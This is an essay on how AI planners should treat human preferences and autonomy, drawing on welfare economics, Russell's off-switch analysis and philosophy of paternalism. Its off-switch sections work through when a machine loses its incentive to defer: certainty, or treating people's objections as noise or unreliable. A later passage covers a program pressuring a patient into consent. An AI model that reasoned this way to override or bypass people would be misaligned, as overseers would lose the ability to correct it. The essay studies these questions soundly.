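Many pairs of preferences and ways of choosing fit the same behaviour equally well. A man who buys soda for 4 may value it at more than 4 and choose perfectly. He may dislike it and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing and buy from habit. Each pair predicts every purchase correctly, so observing more purchases cannot show which is correct.

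Scientists usually choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not help here, because absurd pairs of this kind are among the simplest available. An observer needs extra assumptions, such as that regret is usually a sign of error, to reach the sensible account, in which people have complicated wants and make particular kinds of mistake. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are more behaviour to interpret unless the observer assumes that people tend to be sincere.

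The theorem shows that a system cannot learn from data alone which preferences are mistakes. It also needs assumptions, but these need not be arbitrary. People use such assumptions successfully every day; for instance, nobody seriously thinks that the man buys soda because he hates it. When a program reports that residents do not really want their village school, that finding depends partly on an assumption somebody built in, and the residents are entitled to know what it was.

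### Letting people judge afterwards

Many welfarists answer these doubts by letting the person concerned judge whether they are better off. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend arranging options to steer people towards better decisions, say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase Grill discusses in *Respect for what?*. Goodin applied the same idea to government. If officials override a mistaken preference and people later become grateful, elections held afterwards can hold the officials to account. Goodin wanted institutions that gave officials enough freedom to do this, but not enough to avoid answering to voters altogether.

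Some policies would fail this test, and it needs no theory of the inner self, only a question that people can answer. But approval after the fact may be adaptation of the kind Elster described. Someone who has lost an option for good has a reason to decide that it was never worth having, so a planner learns very little from their approval. Elster's remarks suggest a stricter test, in which people try the new arrangement, have a real chance to return to the old one, and then say which they prefer.

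The soda tax can also hide the planner's mistakes. If the planner is wrong and the crate would have given the buyer a benefit of 5, the tax keeps him from buying it and finding out. He has no bad experience to report, and a later survey may find him satisfied. A planner can avoid this by taxing some places and not others, or by lifting the tax for a while, and comparing what people say. That takes time and gives up some of the expected gain, so an optimiser rewarded only for that gain would have little reason to do it.

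Harsanyi added a consideration that belongs in the calculation even when the planner is right. He thought that people assign a positive value to free personal choice, and that many would rather live in a somewhat less accomplished society than in one with rules for every minute of the day. In his notation, an option with the lower outcome utility W** is still permissible beside a better one worth W* if

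W** + V ≥ W*

where V is the value of having the choice. He was writing about how much morality may demand of a person, but a welfarist can apply the same allowance to law. If the city banned soda outright, the mistaken buyer would save 1, and a buyer who valued making his own decision at more than 1 would still be worse off.

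## The case for making people's preferences the standard

The case for taxing soda depended on a planner's claim that a crate was worth 3 to a buyer who expected it to be worth 5. Many economists, and some AI researchers, object to that claim. They hold that an optimiser should have no goal of its own, and so no valuation to set against the buyer's. It should get people what they prefer, as far as resources allow, and efficiency means doing this well. A preference therefore cannot conflict with efficiency, though it can conflict with another person's preference, as when a mother wants a late school start and her neighbour wants lower taxes.

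### Consumers who need not be consistent

*Consumer sovereignty* is the principle that consumers' choices should decide what an economy produces. If people buy white bread when brown would be healthier, a baker who bakes white is doing what he should. Economists usually defend the principle by saying that people have stable preferences and that markets satisfy them. The defence looks weak if a worker picks an apple early in the afternoon and chocolate later.

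Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, wanted to keep consumer sovereignty without assuming that people are consistent. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging an economy by the opportunities it gives people. In his model, rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers whose choices may follow no pattern, and the resulting economy still meets his criterion. Roughly, this is because a trader can make money by offering any feasible trade that a consumer would accept and nobody yet offers. The worker finds both the apple and the chocolate on sale, and nobody has to work out which he really prefers.

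This position rests on a view Sugden takes from David Hume, that reason cannot judge a desire to be correct or mistaken. In *Measuring Opportunity*, he therefore measures how much opportunity people have to satisfy any preferences they might turn out to have. His later work treats people as responsible agents instead of rational ones. Welfare economists usually write as if advising a benevolent planner, but Sugden writes for citizens who might make agreements that benefit them all. Such citizens have an obvious reason to want more options, and much less reason to appoint someone to correct their choices. An AI system that ran a society would be an actual planner of the kind Sugden declines to advise.

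A welfarist will reply that an opportunity to ruin one's health is not worth much. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden answered critics of his 2018 book who had raised the place of welfare. He said that opportunity comes before welfare and before particular parts of it, such as health. That follows if the question is which rules citizens could all agree to, but a welfarist is asking a different question. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a separate objection, that Sugden's idea of agency draws too little on psychology.

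The harder problem for a city is that many changes give options to some people by taking them from others. Boston's plan would have moved some schools to hours that other schools were losing. A city can't use the principle that more opportunity is better than less to rank two timetables when each gives some families an hour they wouldn't have under the other.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came to a similar position because he worried about losing control of machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom write the objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong one will resist interference. He thinks the field took a definition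 of intelligence that suits human beings, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are not.

His alternative has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. An earlier version, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, also stated that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate wish to protect itself.

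Boston's program followed the standard model. Policymakers fixed the weights in its objective, and the 9,000 signatures on the petition could not change that objective. A program built on Russell's principles would have treated the petition as evidence that the objective was wrong.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows why uncertainty should make such a machine defer. The machine can take an action at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the machine off; or switch itself off. The action is worth some amount U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the machine is uncertain about it.

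Suppose a program that manages a woman's calendar could cancel her regular Thursday appointment to free an hour. It puts the chance that she would welcome this at 70%, with a gain of 4, and the chance that the appointment matters to her at 30%, with a loss of 6. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the program does | If she would welcome it (70%) | If she would not (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
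| Cancels at once | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Proposes and waits | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because she will stop the program exactly when cancelling would hurt her. Waiting gains 1.8 over cancelling at once, which is the 30% chance of harm multiplied by the 6 she would have lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. This resembles the familiar result in decision theory that free information cannot make a rational decision worse on average.

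The argument holds only if her answer carries information about what the appointment means to her. If the program modelled her as saying yes at random 70% of the time, whatever the appointment meant to her, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, and cancelling at once would be better. A machine that models people's objections as noise therefore has no reason to let them switch it off.

### When the reason to defer runs out

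The program would have no incentive to wait if it were sure that she would welcome the cancellation. Waiting and acting would then both be worth 4, and any chance of her refusing by mistake would make acting the better choice.

Human error also weakens the case for waiting. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which beats the 1.0 from acting as long as she errs less than about 39% of the time. If the program then learns more about her and becomes 95% confident that she would welcome the change, acting at once is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, so it should wait only if she errs less than about 7% of the time. The threshold falls because the program now has less to learn from her, even though she is as reliable as before.

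Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's reliability. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They are plainly right about toddlers, but a system that ran a city might come to rate its citizens as similarly unreliable, especially if its designers had given it the evidence about cravings and careless reasoning that welfarists cite.

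In a more recent analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person sends the machine a signal about her preferences, and a learned model uses it to estimate what she wants. If her rationality is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain, and even that may not be enough. In practice, this means avoiding learned models that produce a single best guess with no measure of doubt.

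Russell's principles therefore give people a veto only for as long as the machine can learn something from it. This is useful, but it is weaker than a right to decide. The veto also depends on sound assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine cannot infer these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Two parents and one school bell

With more than one person, the machine needs a rule for combining preferences. A *social welfare function* gives each possible outcome x a score, and the best-known kind is a weighted sum:

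W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each U measures how highly one person ranks the outcome, and each w is that person's weight. A theorem by Harsanyi leads many AI researchers to this form. If every person and the machine itself satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the machine's score has to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who might turn out to be anybody would assign the same chance to being each person.

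Suppose a school can open at 7:15 or at 9:30. Ruth is a nurse on early shifts, and Omar works late in a restaurant.

| Start | Ruth | Omar | Equal weights | Omar's weight at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 9:30 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14.5 |

With equal weights, the school opens at 7:15. If Omar's weight is more than 1.2 times Ruth's, it opens at 9:30, even though neither of them has changed their mind. A *maximin* rule, which counts only the score of whoever is worst off, also gives 9:30, because the lower score is 4 at 9:30 and 2 at 7:15.

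Equal weights mean little until someone has fixed the units. Doubling both of Omar's numbers leaves his ranking unchanged but changes the result, because the later start would then win by 18 to 14. Omar's choices cannot show whether his 7 is the same size as Ruth's. Boston's method of rescaling every answer from 0 to 1 would give each parent a 1 and a 0 and produce a tie. Whichever method the analysts adopt, they are making a moral judgment about how to compare two people that the preferences themselves do not settle.

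Like the bus formula, the preference view weighs Omar's preference against what it would take to satisfy it, but it uses a different unit. Omar would gain 5 from the later start and Ruth would lose 6, so with equal weights Ruth's preference prevails. If the later start needed an extra bus, the bus would count against it only because other residents wanted the money spent on something else.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone

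Ruth and Omar's case also shows why "do what people want" is an incomplete instruction. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects. A calendar program that served Ruth perfectly might lobby the school for 7:15 every week, even though this would leave Omar worse off.

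The difference lies in *externalities*, which are effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. Korinek and Balwit describe an operator, Mark, whose recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the system has a direct alignment failure. If he knows about it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering could help in the first case, but the second calls for rules that bind Mark.

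They want society to weigh the harm from externalities against the benefit, rather than eliminate externalities altogether, since a system that creates a great deal of value while displacing some jobs may still be worth having. In one of their examples, each person's welfare rises by the same amount with every extra unit of consumption. Equal-weight welfare is then just total consumption, and maximising it is the same as maximising economic efficiency with no regard to who gets what. An official who says he is only pursuing efficiency in this sense has already chosen a social welfare function, one in which an extra dollar adds as much to a millionaire's welfare as to a cleaner's.

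Korinek and Balwit accept that no complete social ranking is available in practice, partly because of Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of combining individual rankings. They require only that an AI system not choose B over A when nearly everyone agrees that A is better, and human rights express some of that agreement. When people disagree, the preference standard does not determine what the system should do, and people have to settle the matter through politics. That seems right, but it means the standard does not cover most of what people in a city argue about. Boston's families, for example, broadly agreed that teenagers should start school later but disagreed about who should get up at five.

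### Costly tastes and other people's lives

Some people need far more than others to be equally satisfied. Suppose a city has $100 to divide between a beer drinker, who gains one unit of satisfaction from each dollar, and a lover of fine wine, who needs four dollars for each unit. If the city aims for equal satisfaction, the wine lover gets $80 and the beer drinker gets $20. If it aims for the most total satisfaction, the beer drinker gets everything. Neither division looks fair, because the first rewards expensive tastes and the second punishes them.

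A defender of consumer sovereignty can avoid both results by giving each of them $50 and letting them shop. The wine lover ends up less satisfied, but he pays for his own taste, at a price that reflects what other people would pay for the same land and labour. This reply is persuasive about wine but a poor answer for a pupil who needs a bus with a wheelchair lift, which also costs more than an ordinary bus. The two cases look alike in a list of preferences and their costs. Sugden argues that a market cannot be expected to equalise opportunities, and that social insurance should partly compensate people for bad luck. Whoever runs such a scheme has to decide which costly wants count as bad luck, and cannot tell this from how strong the wants are.

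Preferences about other people's lives raise a different problem. Russell lists the wishes of evil people among the unsolved problems of his approach, along with wishes for relative standing. If two neighbours each want the taller house, every storey that pleases one displeases the other, and a machine serving both could build indefinitely without making either better off. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on malice or envy. A broader rule counts only what people want for their own lives. It excludes the neighbours' wishes to outdo each other and a religious bigot's wishes about how others live, and it stops a popular person's interests from being counted again through everyone who wishes him well. But it also excludes a mother's wish for her daughter to sleep until seven and a citizen's wish to live among equals, which most people would regard as some of their best preferences. Keeping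 these while excluding the bad ones requires judging which preferences are good, and the preference view was meant to avoid that judgement.

### What people click and what they say they want

A machine that infers what people want from what they do may be wrong about even one person. Social media companies make this inference on a large scale. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

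In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users agreed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

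The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). They were also more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the political side their author opposed, whether or not that was the reader's own side (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

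Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Users' behaviour therefore clearly conflicted with their stated wishes on politics, but the audit provides much less evidence that the algorithm went against users' wishes on other subjects.

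Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, and kept the top ten. Anger fell and happiness rose. The new selection also had less partisan hostility, but almost entirely because people had, in effect, asked for fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The exercise used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it cannot show what a whole platform run on stated wishes would look like. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

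A defender of the preference standard can fairly say the audit supports it, because the audit showed an algorithm failing people by their own account. But the standard leaves open which account of their preferences to use. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the range of what people saw did not narrow. This sensible rule came from the researchers' view of what is good for public debate, since the users' answers had left those tweets tied.

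### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the root problem is treating preferences as basic. People form preferences by judging the options against several values, weighing those values where they can, and then deciding. A machine that records only the resulting ranking lacks the reasons behind it, so it will predict their preferences badly when circumstances change.

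Two mothers may give identical survey answers, for instance, both ranking a 9:30 school start above a 7:15 one. One does so because her night shift ends at eight, and the other because her son sleeps badly. If the school opens a free breakfast club at seven with a minibus to collect the children, the first may happily accept the early start, but the second will not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone should try to maximise everyone's combined preferences. They argue that a single planner could not do the calculation, and that no company or government with a realistic chance of building such a planner has an incentive to make it impartial. The more likely outcome is a system that imposes its creators' values. They propose instead that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules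 of the road. A good assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Developers already do something like this when they ask raters whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it.

Standards can also protect people who would be outnumbered if preferences were simply added up. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their answers would favour allowing it. A negotiated standard could give the stories' writers a veto.

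The obvious objection is that people will not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow standards people would have agreed to, that separate groups can run separate systems where they hardly affect one another, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. The last reply is strong, but the other two help least when a system serves a whole society. Boston has one fleet of buses, so its families cannot each run their own timetable. Somebody would have to decide what the families would have agreed to, and the school district wrongly thought it knew. The proposal could give Boston's program a narrower job, with limits the families settle in advance, such as Wu's one-hour cap on changes.

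Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, largely accepts this critique and extends it to hospitals, where nurses and doctors follow different professional norms that averaging their preferences would blur. Li also warns that the remedy, negotiation, takes time, organisation and confidence, and that groups with less of these may end up with standards that suit them worse.

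## The case for treating a person's decision as settling the matter

The calendar program in the off-switch example asks a woman before cancelling her appointment only while her answer could still give it new information. People who prioritise autonomy object that this treats her refusal only as evidence, when it is a decision about her own Thursday. They think that decision binds the program even if the program could correctly predict that she would enjoy the free hour more.

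Welfarists may discount what a person wants, and defenders of preference satisfaction weigh it against what other people want. On both views, someone else makes the calculation, so she doesn't decide the matter even if her preference carries enormous weight and nearly always prevails.

### Bob, Carl and the feeding tube

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) explains the difference using the example of Bob, a stroke patient who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor should not operate, though she may try to change Bob's mind.

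Groll then imagines a doctor who reaches the right result in the wrong way. She considers what would be good for Bob, gives great weight to his wishes, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob could reasonably reply that it was not her decision to make. She is doing what he wants because he wants it, but she has treated his refusal as one factor in her own judgment about what is good for him.

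This doctor treated Bob's will as *substantively decisive* (Groll writes "substantially"), meaning it outweighed everything else. She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, meaning it settles the question without anyone weighing it. Groll compares Bob's refusal to an order that only Bob has the authority to give. Such an order is meant to exclude other considerations from the doctor's deliberation, so it does not have to outweigh them.

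Another patient, Carl, needs the same tube and also refuses it. But he is confused about where he is, believes his doctor is conspiring against him, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Someone else has to decide for him, and that person may properly weigh his refusal. Forcing surgery on Carl could traumatise him, and shaping his own life as far as he can may be part of what makes it go well. If these reasons prevail, Carl, like Bob, will go without the tube because he does not want it, but only Bob will have made the decision himself.

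Groll also contrasts orders with expert claims. An expert's claim gives us less reason to believe it as the evidence against it grows, and none once we know it is false. A legitimate demand can still give us a reason to comply even when we know complying will do no good. Russell's machine treats a refusal as evidence, like an expert's claim. On Groll's account, Bob's refusal would bind his doctor even if she were certain he would be better off with the tube.

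### Where the authority comes from

Groll admits that it is hard to explain why we should not overrule someone who really is about to choose badly. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which cover different cases.

Immanuel Kant held that persons are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick applied this idea to people whose sacrifice would benefit others. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains that he thought using a man in this way fails to respect the fact "that his is the only life he has". If a city forces a man to give up his home so that other residents can have a faster road, he bears the loss and they enjoy the gain, because society is not a larger person who experiences both.

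Nozick concluded that rights are *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought they bind groups and political institutions as well as individuals, and that they exist before any social contract. One can accept side constraints without accepting Nozick's list of them. He defended property rights so strong that he compared taxing earnings to forced labour, and a city that respected them could optimise very little.

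John Stuart Mill held that others may reason or plead with a person for his own good, but may not compel him. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he wrote, in a passage that Groll (2018) takes as a starting point in *Paternalism and Rights*. A well-known difficulty is that very few actions concern only the person who performs them. Mill did allow an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Grill thinks even a mistaken choice like this deserves some respect, because our choices are part of who we are.

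Seana Shiffrin argues that the wrong in paternalism is *substituted judgment*. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when she replaces someone else's judgment with her own, on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks hers is better. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) cites Shiffrin's example of a man who refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks the friend asks for help too often and ought to learn carpentry. The man does not interfere with his friend's freedom, but he acts on his own judgment about how the friend should develop instead of the friend's.

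Shiffrin's complaint can apply to a program even if the program has no opinion of its own about whose judgment is better. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016), which builds on her account, compares paternalism to cruelty. We understand cruelty by thinking of someone who hurts others knowingly, but people can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance. Similarly, if a benefits system hides an option from claimants because its designers expect them to misuse it, the system substitutes the designers' judgment for the claimants', whatever goes on inside the software.

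Nozick's *experience machine*, a thought experiment about welfare, also bears on this question. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Lecture notes from Pomona College present the example as an attack on hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. They present side constraints as a separate attack on the idea that the right act is the one that produces the most good.

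People's reluctance to plug in may partly reflect attachment to the lives they already have, so the example does not refute hedonism on its own. It does suggest that a system that arranged delightful lives for people would leave out something they care about. A welfarist could add that thing to the list of what makes a life go well. Bob's claim is harder for a welfarist to accommodate, because he doesn't have to show that deciding for himself is good for him.

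### What changes when autonomy is a constraint

Suppose a hospital program estimates the benefit B(x) of each treatment x. To take account of what patients decide, its designers could add a term to the objective:

maximise B(x) + w·A(x)

Here A(x) is 1 if the treatment accords with the patient's decision and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight on respecting that decision. Alternatively, they could make the decision a constraint:

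maximise B(x) over the treatments that the patient's decision leaves open

Suppose the feeding tube would benefit Bob by 10 and w, the weight given to his refusal, is 12. The weighted program recommends against surgery. If a new study raises the estimated benefit to 15, the program recommends surgery, although Bob has not changed his mind. Under the constraint, the doctor can tell Bob about the study, but surgery remains ruled out unless he agrees to it. The shadow price of his refusal has risen from 10 to 15, but someone who accepts his authority will not see that as a reason to overrule him.

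The designers could set w so high that no realistic benefit would exceed it. The two programs would then always make the same choice for Bob alone, but they could still choose differently when overriding one person's decision affects how others are treated. Suppose that overriding one patient's refusal would prevent a careless hospital from overriding the refusals of five others. A program that maximises the number of decisions respected would override the one patient's refusal, while a program with a side constraint would not, because the constraint governs what the program itself may do to each patient.

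Critics find this odd, since it seems that anyone who cares about rights should want as few violations as possible. Nozick answered that the one patient is a separate person, not a resource for protecting the other five. But he left open whether a constraint still holds when breaking it would avert a moral catastrophe. Cholbi likewise thinks paternalism is always a strong objection to an act, but not always a decisive one. If designers let a constraint lapse above some level of harm, they are weighing again above that level, and they should state what it is.

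A constraint can also fail if the system can influence the decision it must obey. A program that may not operate without consent can still gain by wearing Bob down until he consents, so the constraint has to cover how the program obtains his agreement. A hospital can test whether its program treats a competent patient's refusal as binding by raising the estimated benefit in a test case and checking whether the program ever overrides the refusal.

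### Refusing to help

Most people use AI systems by asking for help, and a right to refuse treatment does not obviously include a right to assistance. Groll accepts that Bob's right to refuse surgery does not entitle him to demand it, since a doctor can have reasons for declining that are unrelated to Bob's good.

In *Paternalism and Rights*, though, Groll argues that withholding help can wrong someone too. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned that she may soon lose her hearing. She can only get to tonight's concert in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. The keys are his, so he violates none of her property rights. Groll thinks he still wrongs her, because a competent adult has the right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for her own good. Other people need her authorisation to do this, which they can usually assume when they give presents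 or throw surprise parties. Rob would not wrong her if he kept the car at home because he needed it himself.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about people's long-term well-being. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the model should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

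In Groll's terms, this means the model gives the user's will heavy weight but still weighs it against other considerations. That may be reasonable for a system that talks to strangers and cannot tell whether a user is like Bob or like Carl. But when the user is plainly competent and the only reason to refuse is the user's own good, the model is in Rob's position, and on Groll's argument it should treat the user's decision as settling the matter.

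### One book and two readers

So far, respecting a decision has harmed only the person who made it. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a small amount of individual liberty can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer. His example has two people, a prude and someone who enjoys lewd books, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain as obscene. Either the prude reads the book, the lewd reader reads it, or nobody does.

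| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the lewd reader. The lewd reader would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more.

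Now suppose that each man decides about his own reading. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude should decide, so "nobody" ranks above "prude". If the choice is between the lewd reader reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd reader should decide, so "lewd reader" ranks above "nobody". Both men prefer "prude" to "lewd reader", so a planner who honours unanimous preferences must rank those two in that order. The result is a cycle:

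prude reads > lewd reader reads > nobody reads > prude reads

Whichever option the planner picks, one of the other two ranks above it. Sen's theorem shows more generally that no rule for making social choices can handle every possible set of individual preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

If each man decides for himself, the lewd reader reads the book and the prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, so having only the prude read it would be a Pareto improvement. A system that searched for such improvements would make the prude read a book he hates and keep it from the man who wants to read it, and it could truthfully report that both preferred the new arrangement.

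Hillinger and Lapham replied that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. On this view the conflict disappears, because the prude's distress is enough to remove liberalism's protection from the lewd reader's choice. Sen (1971) answered that a liberty which lapses whenever somebody objects is an "empty box". People need protection for what they read, wear and say mainly when others, perhaps a majority, disapprove.

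Nozick thought the mistake was to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights* (Mezzetti, 1987) quotes him as writing that rights set the limits within which a social choice takes place, by excluding some options and fixing others. The prude decides not to read and the lewd reader decides to read, and each decision removes a different option. Only one option is left, so the planner has nothing to rank and no cycle can arise. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden counts himself among those who agree with Nozick that Sen's theorem mischaracterises liberty.

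This reply removes the contradiction, but as Mezzetti points out, Nozick's scheme can still lead to outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative. The two men might avoid this by agreeing that the prude will read the book and the lewd reader will leave it alone. A free exchange of that kind respects both of them. Unlike the same result imposed by the system, it lets either man refuse, and a man who would like the outcome may still not want to give up his choice of what to read.

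Mezzetti also worked out when rights and efficiency fit together. He splits each social arrangement into separate features:

x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In Mezzetti's scheme, each person controls one personal feature, such as what she reads, and society controls a public feature, such as the library's opening hours. People first settle their own features. Society then chooses the public feature, counting only what people want from that feature itself. If nobody cares about anybody else's personal feature, the result is also Pareto-efficient in the ordinary sense. Sen's paradox therefore depends on preferences about how other people live, like the prude's. Mezzetti doubted that rights should always come before efficiency, but a designer could follow his scheme by letting people's own decisions fix part of the arrangement before the optimiser starts on the rest.

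### When following an expert makes sense

Someone who values autonomy can still have good reason to obey. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority can serve the people who submit to it. According to his *normal justification thesis*, an adviser normally has authority over a woman if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the adviser's directives than by trying to work out those reasons herself.

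Suppose a woman has diabetes, and an insulin program picks the better of two doses 95% of the time, while she picks it 80% of the time. She has a reason to control her blood sugar, and she will do so more successfully by following the program. If she checks every dose and follows the program only when she agrees with it, she will be right only 80% of the time. Raz therefore thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own assessment, not merely add to it. Following the program is also her own decision, and she can reverse it.

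Raz added the condition that the thesis applies only to matters on which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Insulin doses meet this condition for most people, but the choice of a husband does not, even if a program could predict happy marriages better than anyone in love could.

The thesis is the strongest case an autonomy theorist could offer for a very capable AI system, but it supports less than a planner might hope. The system must serve the person's own reasons, so an insulin program tuned to save the hospital money would fail the test however accurate it was. Authority also varies by person and by topic. Raz observed that an expert on drugs may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although most of his neighbours are. Anyone defending a system that ran a whole city would have to show that it improved on each resident's own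 judgment in each area, and could rarely do so.

According to Groll, Stephen Darwall objected that someone can pass Raz's test without having authority. If a man's neighbour knows far more than he does about investing, he would be foolish to ignore her advice, but she has no standing to order him to sell his shares. On this view, a system's record of good results shows that following it would be wise, but someone still has to give it the right to command. The objection seems sound for personal matters, but it is less persuasive when people need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, because nobody can then act well on their own judgment alone.

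### What people give up to keep a decision

Raz's condition requires some idea of when deciding for oneself matters more than getting the best answer, and people's behaviour offers a little evidence about that. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested experimentally whether people value control for its own sake, which is hard to measure because people usually keep control to get what they want.

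In a game designed by Bartling and colleagues, each participant in the role of principal could choose a task and a level of effort herself, or let an agent with different preferences choose. If she delegated, she could require a minimum level of effort from the agent. A higher minimum made delegation better for her, so the lowest minimum at which she would delegate showed how much she wanted to keep control.

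Fear of risk could produce the same behaviour, so the researchers also asked participants to value the corresponding gambles with no decision attached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman delegates only when delegation offers her a gamble she values at 115, while keeping control offers one she values at 100. She then values control at 15, apart from anything it helps her to get. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights in this way and gave up some expected earnings to keep them.

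Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, used experiments in France and Japan to study why people value control over decisions. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control. Of the three motives tested (independence from others, power over others, and self-reliance), only self-reliance had a significant effect. People who want to rely on themselves may be no more willing to hand a decision to a machine than to a person, though the experiments did not measure attitudes to AI.

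These results support Harsanyi's allowance for the value of free choice. But the amount a person would pay to keep control is something to weigh against other considerations, and it cannot show that the person has the right to decide. A patient who would pay nothing to keep control of his treatment still has the right to refuse the feeding tube, and a rich patient's willingness to pay more does not give her a stronger right.

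### Who counts as able to decide

Bob's authority depends on his competence, so a system that respects competent decisions has to determine who is competent. The easiest and worst method is to assume that anyone who rejects the system's advice is confused. That would put Bob in the same category as Carl and leave nobody with the authority to disagree with the system. Groll warns that making poor choices is not enough to make someone incompetent. Competence also depends on the decision, so a man with dementia who can no longer manage his savings may still be able to decide where he wants to live.

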